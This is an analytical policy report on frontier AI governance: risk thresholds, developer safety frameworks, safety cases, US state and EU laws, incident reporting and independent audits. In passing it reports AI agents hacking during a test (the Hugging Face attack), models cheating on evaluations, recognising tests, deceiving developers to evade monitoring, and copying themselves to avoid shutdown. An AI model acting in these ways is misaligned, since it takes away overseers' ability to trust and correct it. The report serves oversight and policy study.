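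The adversarial collaboration suggests that such agreements are possible on harder questions. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if testers found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. That is still far below the concerned group's 25%, but one participant thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. People who share that view could agree now on what a government should do after such a finding. Not all sceptics would share it, so organisers of similar projects should ask participants about actions as well as probabilities.

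A usable agreement has to specify the test, the conditions for running it, the result that triggers action, the action itself and the deadline. It should also include what happens if nobody runs the test, because otherwise a developer could avoid the action by not running it.

### Where conditional agreement can fail

The parties may change their criteria once they know the result. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that people can interpret a question such as whether an AI will resist being shut down differently. Someone who expects danger imagines a system that defies a government, while someone who doesn't expect it imagines an incident that meets the definition only on a technicality. When the incident happens, each can say that it is not what they had in mind. For GPT-5.6 Sol, whether a condition set at a time horizon of 40 hours was met would have depended on how METR counted cheating.

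Detailed wording reduces this problem but cannot remove it, and sometimes a condition should change, for example because its benchmark turns out to be faulty or saturated. A sensible rule would let the parties change a condition only before they know the result, and require them to publish their reasons. If the result is disputed, the action could take effect while a neutral body decides whether the condition was met. That would remove the incentive to prolong the dispute, though a false alarm would then do the developer some harm.

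Conflicts of interest matter most when the parties choose the condition. A developer usually knows more than anyone else about what its next model can do, so it can propose a condition that it expects the model not to meet. Concerned researchers have interests too, since their funding and reputation may depend on the danger being taken seriously. Disclosure helps only a little, because readers cannot tell how much a declared interest affected the outcome. It is better for people with opposing interests to draft the condition together and for someone who depends on neither side to run the test.

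False consensus is harder to detect. Participants may agree on a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" because each gives it a different meaning. They may also reach agreement by leaving out the people who would object, or the topics those people would dispute. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. This made the report more focused, but agreement within it is not evidence that frontier risks deserve priority over the subjects it leaves out.

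Conditional agreements may also fail to hold once the condition is met. A sceptic who gives the condition a 1% chance can accept a very burdensome response because they do not expect it to be needed. If the condition is met, they may discover objections they had no reason to consider before. Organisers can test for this by asking every participant to assume that the condition has just been met and to write down the best argument against acting on it. If several find an argument they would accept, they have not yet agreed on the response.

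## Turning evidence into thresholds

An agreement to act under a stated condition needs a threshold, the level at which a safeguard or restriction is required. Legislators and developers have set thresholds for three quantities: the computing power used in training, the model's capabilities, and the risk of harm.

### Computing power, capability and risk

| Threshold | What it measures | When it can trigger | How it fails |
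|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Arithmetic operations used in training | Before training begins | Efficient models stay below it, and harmless ones can exceed it |
| Capability | What a model can do in tests | Once there is a version to test | Tests can miss an ability or become too easy, and they ignore who will have access |
| Risk | Probability or expected amount of harm | At any time, even for a planned model | Estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more |

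Computing power is easy to count but becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below the threshold in the American statutes. Counting training operations also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it runs, which had a large effect in AISI's hacking tests.

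In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed that AI companies had defined their thresholds by capability and, unlike other industries, did not seem to use risk thresholds. They recommended using both. A company would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then use a risk model to find the capability level at which risk reaches that limit. It would base its decisions mainly on the capability threshold, because capability is easier to measure reliably than risk.

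Suppose a regulator will tolerate 0.01 additional successful attacks a year. If 100 people try each year and screening stops 90% of them, a model may raise the success rate of the other ten by at most 1 in 1,000, which is the capability threshold. If 1,000 people try, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,000. The number of attackers is still uncertain, but a developer that publishes this calculation, rather than the threshold alone, lets critics see which assumption to challenge.

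### Three safety frameworks compared

The table summarises the thresholds in three developers' safety frameworks, which set out their tests and safeguards. The wording for OpenAI and Google DeepMind comes from Anterola and colleagues, and the wording for Anthropic comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Area | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
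|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | High: automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws. Critical: does the same against many hardened critical systems with previously unknown flaws, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | None | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
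| Biological and chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering itself | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training. New weapons: replaces the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
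| Automated AI research | Produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or automation doubles the pace of progress | Progress accelerates substantially from historical rates |

Anthropic has a fourth threshold, for AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly sabotage work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely.

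OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm it adds. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, for example if few attackers could access it. Anthropic describes its thresholds in words but does not specify in advance which test results would cross them.

Developers also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who uses its model with one who has the tools of 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic compares its model with the best AI of 2023. Fixed dates matter because a developer that compared its model with last month's AI might find little uplift even if novices had become far more dangerous since 2021.

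In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber and introduced additional safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on AISI's simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for it to cross. Anthropic can still act without one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company delayed a new model in November, partly because of the danger of unauthorised hacking. But without a published threshold, outsiders have no rule against which to check such a decision.

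### GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level

In August 2026, OpenAI said that its unreleased model Astra had performed well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cyber. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes efforts to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level, the first model it had placed there. The company said that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

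Two days later, OpenAI released the model. In OpenAI's framework, "Critical" means that a model needs stronger safeguards during development and before release, not that it is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed and says that OpenAI significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these protections may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

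OpenAI deserves some credit for tightening its controls while the evidence was still preliminary. But the company made the designation itself, and the threshold does not define how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" one must be. Irregular found that Astra solved 38% of a set of realistic hacking challenges, which is relevant, but no pass mark links that score to the Critical level. Another developer could reasonably interpret the same results differently.

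The Critical threshold would also have applied too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, only at the High level. The attack took place during testing, so a threshold that applies only at release would miss cases like it.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

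Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive gave TIME a similar reason.

Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving models that have crossed its threshold for automated research. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is the situation where pausing would hurt Anthropic most.

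GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not keep. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for developers and governments to trust one another. Both points are persuasive. A regulator should probably conclude that a developer might withdraw a voluntary threshold when it becomes burdensome.

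None of the four later versions, up to July 2026, restored the pledge. Anthropic (2026) explains that the first, in April, only clarified that the company remains free to pause when it thinks this is appropriate. The November delay was a discretionary decision of this kind.

Other revisions changed the thresholds themselves. The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" expert teams. Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met this description if it was read literally, and in May it replaced the wording with the stricter test in the table. The old wording may well have been poor, but when a company raises a threshold that its models have arguably reached, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or avoiding the requirements that come with reaching the threshold.

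### A threshold met by expectation

In July, Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research. Progress now counts as doubled only if it is twice as fast as both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate seen without it. Four months later, the company told investors it had met this threshold, a day after saying that its newest released model did not appear to meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models.

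In its August risk report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which reviewed the relevant section without redactions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. Anthropic illustrates a doubling with a baseline in which effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) grows ninefold a year. Doubling that pace would mean 81-fold annual growth, while a factor of 1.97 would mean about 76-fold. Existing measures of AI progress are unlikely to distinguish these two rates reliably. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

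Including expected progress makes the threshold trigger earlier, which is useful because an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores only after it has begun. But outsiders can't evaluate the determination because Anthropic has not published enough of the forecasts behind it.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause. It plans to log all critical AI development activity and have AI systems check the logs for problems. It also plans ambitious security research and externally reviewed reports. The promises to delay could now matter more, but whether they apply depends on how Anthropic judges its rivals.

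### A common threshold in dollars

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds common to all developers, so that outsiders can compare and audit them. For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attempts, the probability of success and the harm per success to estimate how much harm a model at the level of Mythos Preview would add.

They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year without AI, and divide this among ten types of attack. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, 20% more with it, a 12% chance that each additional attempt succeeds, and a loss of $10,000 per success. This comes to $19.2 billion a year, and the ten types together come to $67.9 billion. They then adjust the total for different forms of access:

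| Who can use the model | Added harm per year, central estimate | Range if cybercrime costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with additional safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
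| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion | Less than $0.01 billion |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to reduce effective access to about 1.5% of full public access (1 / 67.9). Across the range for cybercrime costs, this percentage runs from about 0.7% to 7%.

These numbers are less certain than they look. The estimate of total cybercrime comes from outside research, but the division into ten types, the effect of AI and the adjustments for access are the researchers' own assumptions ("priors"), as they acknowledge. The result for vetted users depends almost entirely on a guess about how well vetting works. The calculation also leaves out any benefit defenders get from AI. If better defences offset three-quarters of the harm from phishing and other simple attacks, the total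 would fall to $30.7 billion.

The comparison with $1 billion is also weaker than it appears, because Anterola and colleagues compare a total for the whole year with a figure they took from California's and New York's laws, which apply it to a single incident. Most of their total comes from small losses. Only two of their ten attack types cost more than $1 billion per success on average, and under their assumptions AI would add one such success about every 380 years. Attacks costing over $1 billion could be much more frequent than that, because some attacks cost far more than the average for their type, and the calculation does not include this variation. For instance, if one in ten of the additional attacks through software suppliers caused over $1 billion in damage, that type alone would produce one about every 29 years.

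The dollar estimate also differs little between dangerous models and ordinary ones. A model that never completes AISI's simulated attack would still add an estimated $49.9 billion in harm a year, because so much of the estimated harm comes from simple attacks. A model that completes it in two of ten attempts would add only $6 billion more. Anterola and colleagues therefore do not base their proposed trigger on the dollar figure.

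They found the biological evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no baseline success rate, and no existing test is at once difficult enough, independently validated and broad enough to cover the whole path to an attack. They suggest that a future threshold might trigger if a simulation gave at least a 10% chance that AI had doubled an attacker's probability of success, provided the gain came at the stages where physical access or practical skill is the main obstacle. Experts have not yet supplied the estimates such a simulation would need.

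Their threshold for automated research is progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months. They chose it because three months at that rate yields one extra year of progress, the same amount as Anthropic's doubling yields over a year. They calculate that Mythos Preview improved on its predecessor from November 2025 at 2.7 times the earlier rate, so it did not meet this threshold. The proposal is quite lenient as a minimum for the whole industry, because progress could continue at 2.7 times the normal rate for years without meeting the threshold, even though it would yield more extra progress each year than a doubling.

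### A trigger that one success can set off

The cyber trigger uses AISI's 32-step simulated attack, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and a number of runs chosen in advance. It requires enhanced safeguards when the lower end of the confidence interval for the model's success rate is above zero. Anterola and colleagues say this prevents the outcome from depending on one chance result.

Requiring the lower end of the 95% interval for a model's success rate to be above zero is equivalent to requiring at least one success. A model with a true success rate of zero can never succeed, so even one success rules out zero. The lower end is about 0.25% with one success in ten runs and about 0.025% with one in 100, so both results meet the requirement.

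The chance of triggering the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model with a true success rate of 1% has about a 10% chance of triggering it in ten runs and a 63% chance in 100. A developer that wanted to avoid the trigger would prefer fewer runs, so somebody else should choose the number. Testers should also read the record of a lone success carefully, because the model might have cheated.

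A stricter rule, requiring the lower end of the interval to be above 5%, would need three successes in ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 20% would reach that only about 32% of the time, but it would succeed at least once 89% of the time. One success is therefore the better threshold for an early warning, provided regulators describe it as an early warning.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both passed this trigger in April 2026, so the trigger no longer helps rank the most capable models. Anterola and colleagues propose higher levels for finding flaws independently and for breaking into well-defended targets, but have not yet defined equally precise tests for them.

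### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can combine test results, safeguards and records of past behaviour that no single score could represent. Anthropic moved its policy in this direction when it replaced lists of required controls with a duty to make a "strong argument" about each risk.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, rests its section on misaligned models on eight main claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Four narrower claims support the one about hidden misalignment, drawing on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the training process and direct tests. Critics can accept some claims and dispute others, which they couldn't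 do if Anthropic had published only an overall risk estimate.

Such an argument is weaker if its parts could fail together. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance that a model has hidden dangerous goals, then considers four pieces of evidence that each divide the odds by three. If the pieces are independent, the chance falls to about 0.3%. But if all four depend on the model not recognising tests, and it does recognise them, together they may be worth no more than one piece, and the chance falls only to about 8%. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

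Safety cases can also become a search for reasons to justify a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious hazards. An AI safety case therefore needs a reviewer whose job is to look for ways it could be wrong. Safety cases also work best alongside thresholds, because a developer has to know when to make a new safety argument.

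### Marginal risk

In company frameworks, "marginal risk" usually means the danger that one developer's model adds to what rivals' models already make possible, whereas Bommasani and colleagues use the term for the danger that AI adds to what older tools make possible. The argument behind the companies' usage is that withholding a model protects hardly anyone if a rival has already released an equally capable one without safeguards.

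Anthropic allows this argument under certain conditions. If it considers industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models compare with those of competitors, what the benefits are, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI also uses marginal risk to account for other developers' behaviour.

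Developers can correctly judge that each release adds little risk while the total risk to society grows large. Suppose a rule lets developers release any model that adds no more than one percentage point to the annual chance of a catastrophe, compared with the models already available. After ten such releases, the chance could be ten points higher, even though every developer followed the rule. Fixing the baseline at an earlier date would prevent this, because the limit would then apply to the total increase since that date.

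Developers also have to judge their rivals' safeguards from the outside, and each has a commercial reason to conclude that the others are careless. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes to start a competition to be more responsible, in which some developers set an example and market pressure leads others to follow. But according to Johnson, he also suggested in November that Anthropic would not stand alone while competitors passed it.

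### Who should decide what is tolerable

How much risk to tolerate is a question of values, so it cannot be settled by tests and risk models. At present, developers largely decide for themselves. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk report, which must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Even if they are conscientious, their company earns money from a release, and many of the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in the decision. Anthropic itself says third parties would ideally determine which safety arguments are adequate. Amodei has suggested that new legislation could let a federal centre decide when a pause in training is warranted.

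Other industries offer a precedent for a public limit. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The American AI laws use a similar number of deaths but do not set a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. At a constant rate, that is about 4% a year, or roughly 200 times the British limit. The comparison is loose, since the forecast includes financial damage and covers all AI systems rather than one site. Still, it suggests that AI could not meet the usual industrial standards without much stronger safeguards or much better evidence that the experts are wrong.

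A legislature, or a regulator that answers to one, should set the risk limit after public consultation, and experts should estimate which capabilities would push the risk above it. The limit should cover the whole industry. If it were 1 in 5,000 a year and five developers had equal shares, each could add about 1 in 25,000, and none could justify a larger share because a rival was careless. Dividing the total is also a political question, because equal shares would favour small developers and shares based on usage would favour large ones.

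## Laws that require risk assessment, and who checks the results

The laws now in force require developers to assess catastrophic risk and show the results to someone, but none sets a numerical limit on that risk. The laws differ most in who sees the results and whether anyone independent checks the assessment.

| Law | Developers covered | What they must assess | Who sees the results | Who checks them | Maximum penalty |
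|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Systemic risks from development, release and use | The Commission's AI Office; the public gets summaries at most | The AI Office, which can test models itself; outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
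| California SB 53 (January 2026) | Those above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Catastrophic risk, by the developer's own method | The public (summaries); a state emergency office (internal use) | Nobody outside the company has to | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | The public (summaries); a new office in the Department of Financial Services (internal use) | Nobody outside the company has to | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
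| Illinois SB 315 (January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028) | As in California | As in California | The public (summaries and a redacted audit); a state emergency agency (internal use) | A private auditor, every year | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | None; they concern organisations that verify and audit AI | Nothing compulsory for developers | – | – | – |

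### What the assessment has to contain

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. These include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure.

The Code of Practice sets out the steps for assessing risk. Developers that sign the Code identify the risks a model could pose. For each risk, they gather evidence, run evaluations, build a risk model and estimate the probability and severity of harm. They then compare the result with risk tiers they have already defined, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and explain the decision in a report to the AI Office. Developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

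Europe is the only one of these jurisdictions that asks for a risk model. But the Code lets developers express their estimates in numbers, broad bands or words. One developer may report a "low" risk where another reports 0.3% a year, so the AI Office will struggle to compare them.

Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable while there are few evaluators, but it lets models go without an outside check in the areas where expertise is scarcest.

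The three American states require much less. Under AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer with $500 million or less in revenue only has to publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. The law does not require any particular test or a probability estimate.

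New York and Illinois copied most of this, with small changes. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's text requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's wording gives officials a better basis for rejecting a vague answer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the summaries to be machine-readable. This would make it easy to collect results from several developers, but not to compare them if each developer uses different tests.

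In Europe, the regulator sees more than the public because signatories of the Code publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce a risk. In the American states, the government and the public get the same summaries of assessments for released models, and the statutes do not require developers to send officials a fuller version.

### A vague framework is hard to break

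All three states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but not for having a weak one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks.

Suppose one developer promises to run a hacking test ten times before every release, with 100 million tokens per run. Another promises to "conduct testing as appropriate". If each runs the test three times, only the first has broken the law, although both have the same evidence. Lawyers would therefore have good reason to advise companies to promise less.

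A developer can also weaken its framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could release a model under the new version before outsiders have read it. When Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, readers could compare the two versions and criticise the change. Under the American laws, such public criticism is the main defence against a bad revision.

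The ban on false or misleading statements closes only part of the gap, because a company that accurately describes a poor assessment has still complied. A developer that called its testing rigorous after running almost none would risk a penalty, unless it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

Tests go out of date quickly, as Cybench did. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a much weaker one for giving nobody the power to decide that an assessment is inadequate. The AI Office has that power. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market.

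New York comes closest to this among the states. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the new office can make rules. The statute lets the office consider additional reporting and publication requirements, but it is unclear whether the office could use this power to require developers to improve a poor risk assessment or only to describe it in more detail.

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue (an invented figure), a $1 million American fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The European maximum would be $600 million, or 11 days of revenue. American penalties apply to each violation and can add up, and a lawsuit also damages a company's reputation. Even so, if a week's delay would cost a developer more than $1 million, the fine alone gives it little reason to wait. According to the California committee, an earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum penalty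 of $10 million.

### Models used only inside the company

A developer's staff may use its most capable model for months before the public hears of it. OpenAI attributed most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack to a research model it had not released. The American duty to publish a report on a model applies only when the developer makes the model available to others, so the developer may never publish one for a model that stays inside the company.

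California and New York require a large developer's framework to cover risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. A developer can choose that other schedule itself in California but needs the office's agreement in New York.

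These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records laws. Some secrecy is sensible, since a description of how a model evaded monitoring could help a later model or an attacker do the same. But these laws give the public no way to tell whether a developer's summary is thorough or only a page long. California legislators originally planned to make developers publish these assessments, but dropped the requirement to meet objections from the bill's opponents.

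The duty also covers only a "summary of any assessment". If a company assesses internal use superficially, its summary can be superficial too, and the statute gives the state no specific right to see the underlying work.

Whether the EU's AI Act requires a risk assessment depends on whether the model counts as being on the market. According to the Act's introductory recitals, a model counts if its developer builds it into a product or service for others, but generally not if the developer uses it only for internal processes that don't affect other people's rights. If the developer plans to release the model, the assessment must also cover risks from development. A model that a company keeps permanently for its own research may fall outside the Act, even if the company uses it to build all its later models.

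### Which incidents developers must report

California gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, counted from no later than when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. All three states require developers to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Code's deadlines depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents.

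The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. The American statutes list four types:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

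The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in known damage, so only the last type could apply. OpenAI would have had to report the attack if its agents used deception against the company and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about both conditions. The test was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests probably would not apply.

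If the attack qualified and the reporting period began on July 21, when OpenAI identified its own models, the company's deadline in California was August 5. Under the 72-hour rule, it would have been July 24. Neither report would have needed much detail, because the states' reporting systems require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model.

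Nuclear regulators learned from events like the one at Davis-Besse because they recorded failures that had hurt nobody. Most AI incidents that hurt nobody don't meet the American definition. The California committee notes that legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. This spares officials many minor reports, but it also excludes most of the precursors that would help them estimate the chance of a worse incident.

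Employees can report some of what the incident rules miss. California and Illinois prohibit retaliation against staff who disclose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of their state's act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates on how they are handling a report. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on another team who notices that colleagues skipped a test would have to rely on general whistleblower law. New York's final act has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

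### Voluntary testing and voluntary promises

Most independent testing of frontier models has depended on the developers' consent. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, although developers have often given it early access. Anthropic reportedly decided not to submit its model Mythos 5.1 before release, and AISI could not compel it to do so.

Voluntary access can also bias the published record. If developers submit only the models they expect to do well, the published results will make the models in use look better, on average, than they are. A regulator should therefore want a list of the models that had no outside testing, along with the results for those that did.

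In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 provides for government access to frontier models, but developers take part voluntarily. On September 29, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The government cannot enforce it in court.

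The same month, Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers accept embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the company. He committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever its competitors did, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

Evaluators who stay at a company would have an advantage over those who only visit. METR's investigators misunderstood a basic term in the agents' messages until their third visit to OpenAI. Someone who had worked there for months would probably have known what it meant.

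The Federal Aviation Administration authorises some Boeing employees to approve parts of the company's designs on the agency's behalf. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, a committee of the House of Representatives published the results of an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded had perceived potential undue pressure. Evaluators embedded at an AI developer would not work for the developer, which should reduce such pressure. But they would still share offices with the people they assess and depend on them for information, so it matters a great deal whether they can publish their findings and whether the developer can remove them.

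A voluntary promise can become binding through state law. If a developer's published framework commits it to using the accord's external auditor or embedded evaluators, California can fine it for breaking that commitment. A company that wants to avoid being legally bound therefore has a reason to make such a promise in a speech or an essay rather than in its framework.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as the third of its kind, after California's and New York's, and *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) finds no equivalent audit requirement in the other two. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer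 Protection explained that the delay would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Illinois gives the industry two years less than that version would have.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the act as a move from transparency to verification. The act does move in that direction, but the auditor verifies only compliance with the section on frameworks and disclosures. A developer that fully follows a weak framework can therefore receive a clean report. The required audit doesn't directly cover the deadlines for reporting incidents, which are in a different section, but it should cover the company's own procedures for identifying and responding to incidents.

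Within those limits, the act requires the auditor to say whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The auditor must also describe its methods and the information it reviewed, and disclose its conflicts of interest.

### What makes an audit trustworthy

Financial auditing had the same basic problem, because a company pays its own auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, after the public learned that it had kept large debts and losses out of its accounts. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, moved the choice of auditor from managers to an independent committee of the board, and created a public body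 to inspect audit firms.

These reforms did not make all audits reliable. The new body's inspectors found that in about 40% of the audits they examined in 2022, the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the share for all audits is probably lower. Still, these firms work to detailed standards that the profession has developed over decades. The Illinois act requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no comparable standards exist for the safety of frontier models.

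An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides more direct evidence on who should choose and pay auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's environmental regulator, which requires factories to have their pollution audited. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements.

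Under the ordinary system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers tested the changes as a package, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. It is also easier to repeat a measurement of a chimney's emissions than an assessment of a safety framework. But the experiment is good evidence that auditors' reports are influenced by who controls their next contract.

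Illinois adopted only part of such a system. A developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result, and the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a different one the next year. Suppose each auditor independently has a 30% chance of overlooking a particular failure. If the auditor is assigned at random, the chance that the failure is overlooked is 30%. If the developer can sound out three auditors and hire the most lenient, that chance rises to about 66%.

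Payment can also take forms other than money. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used free credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack with a model from the same family as one that took part in it. METR disclosed the arrangement, and there is no sign that it changed the findings. But if models in that family tend to overlook or excuse certain behaviour, the one METR used might have done so too. The Illinois rules would probably allow free credits that did not depend on the result.

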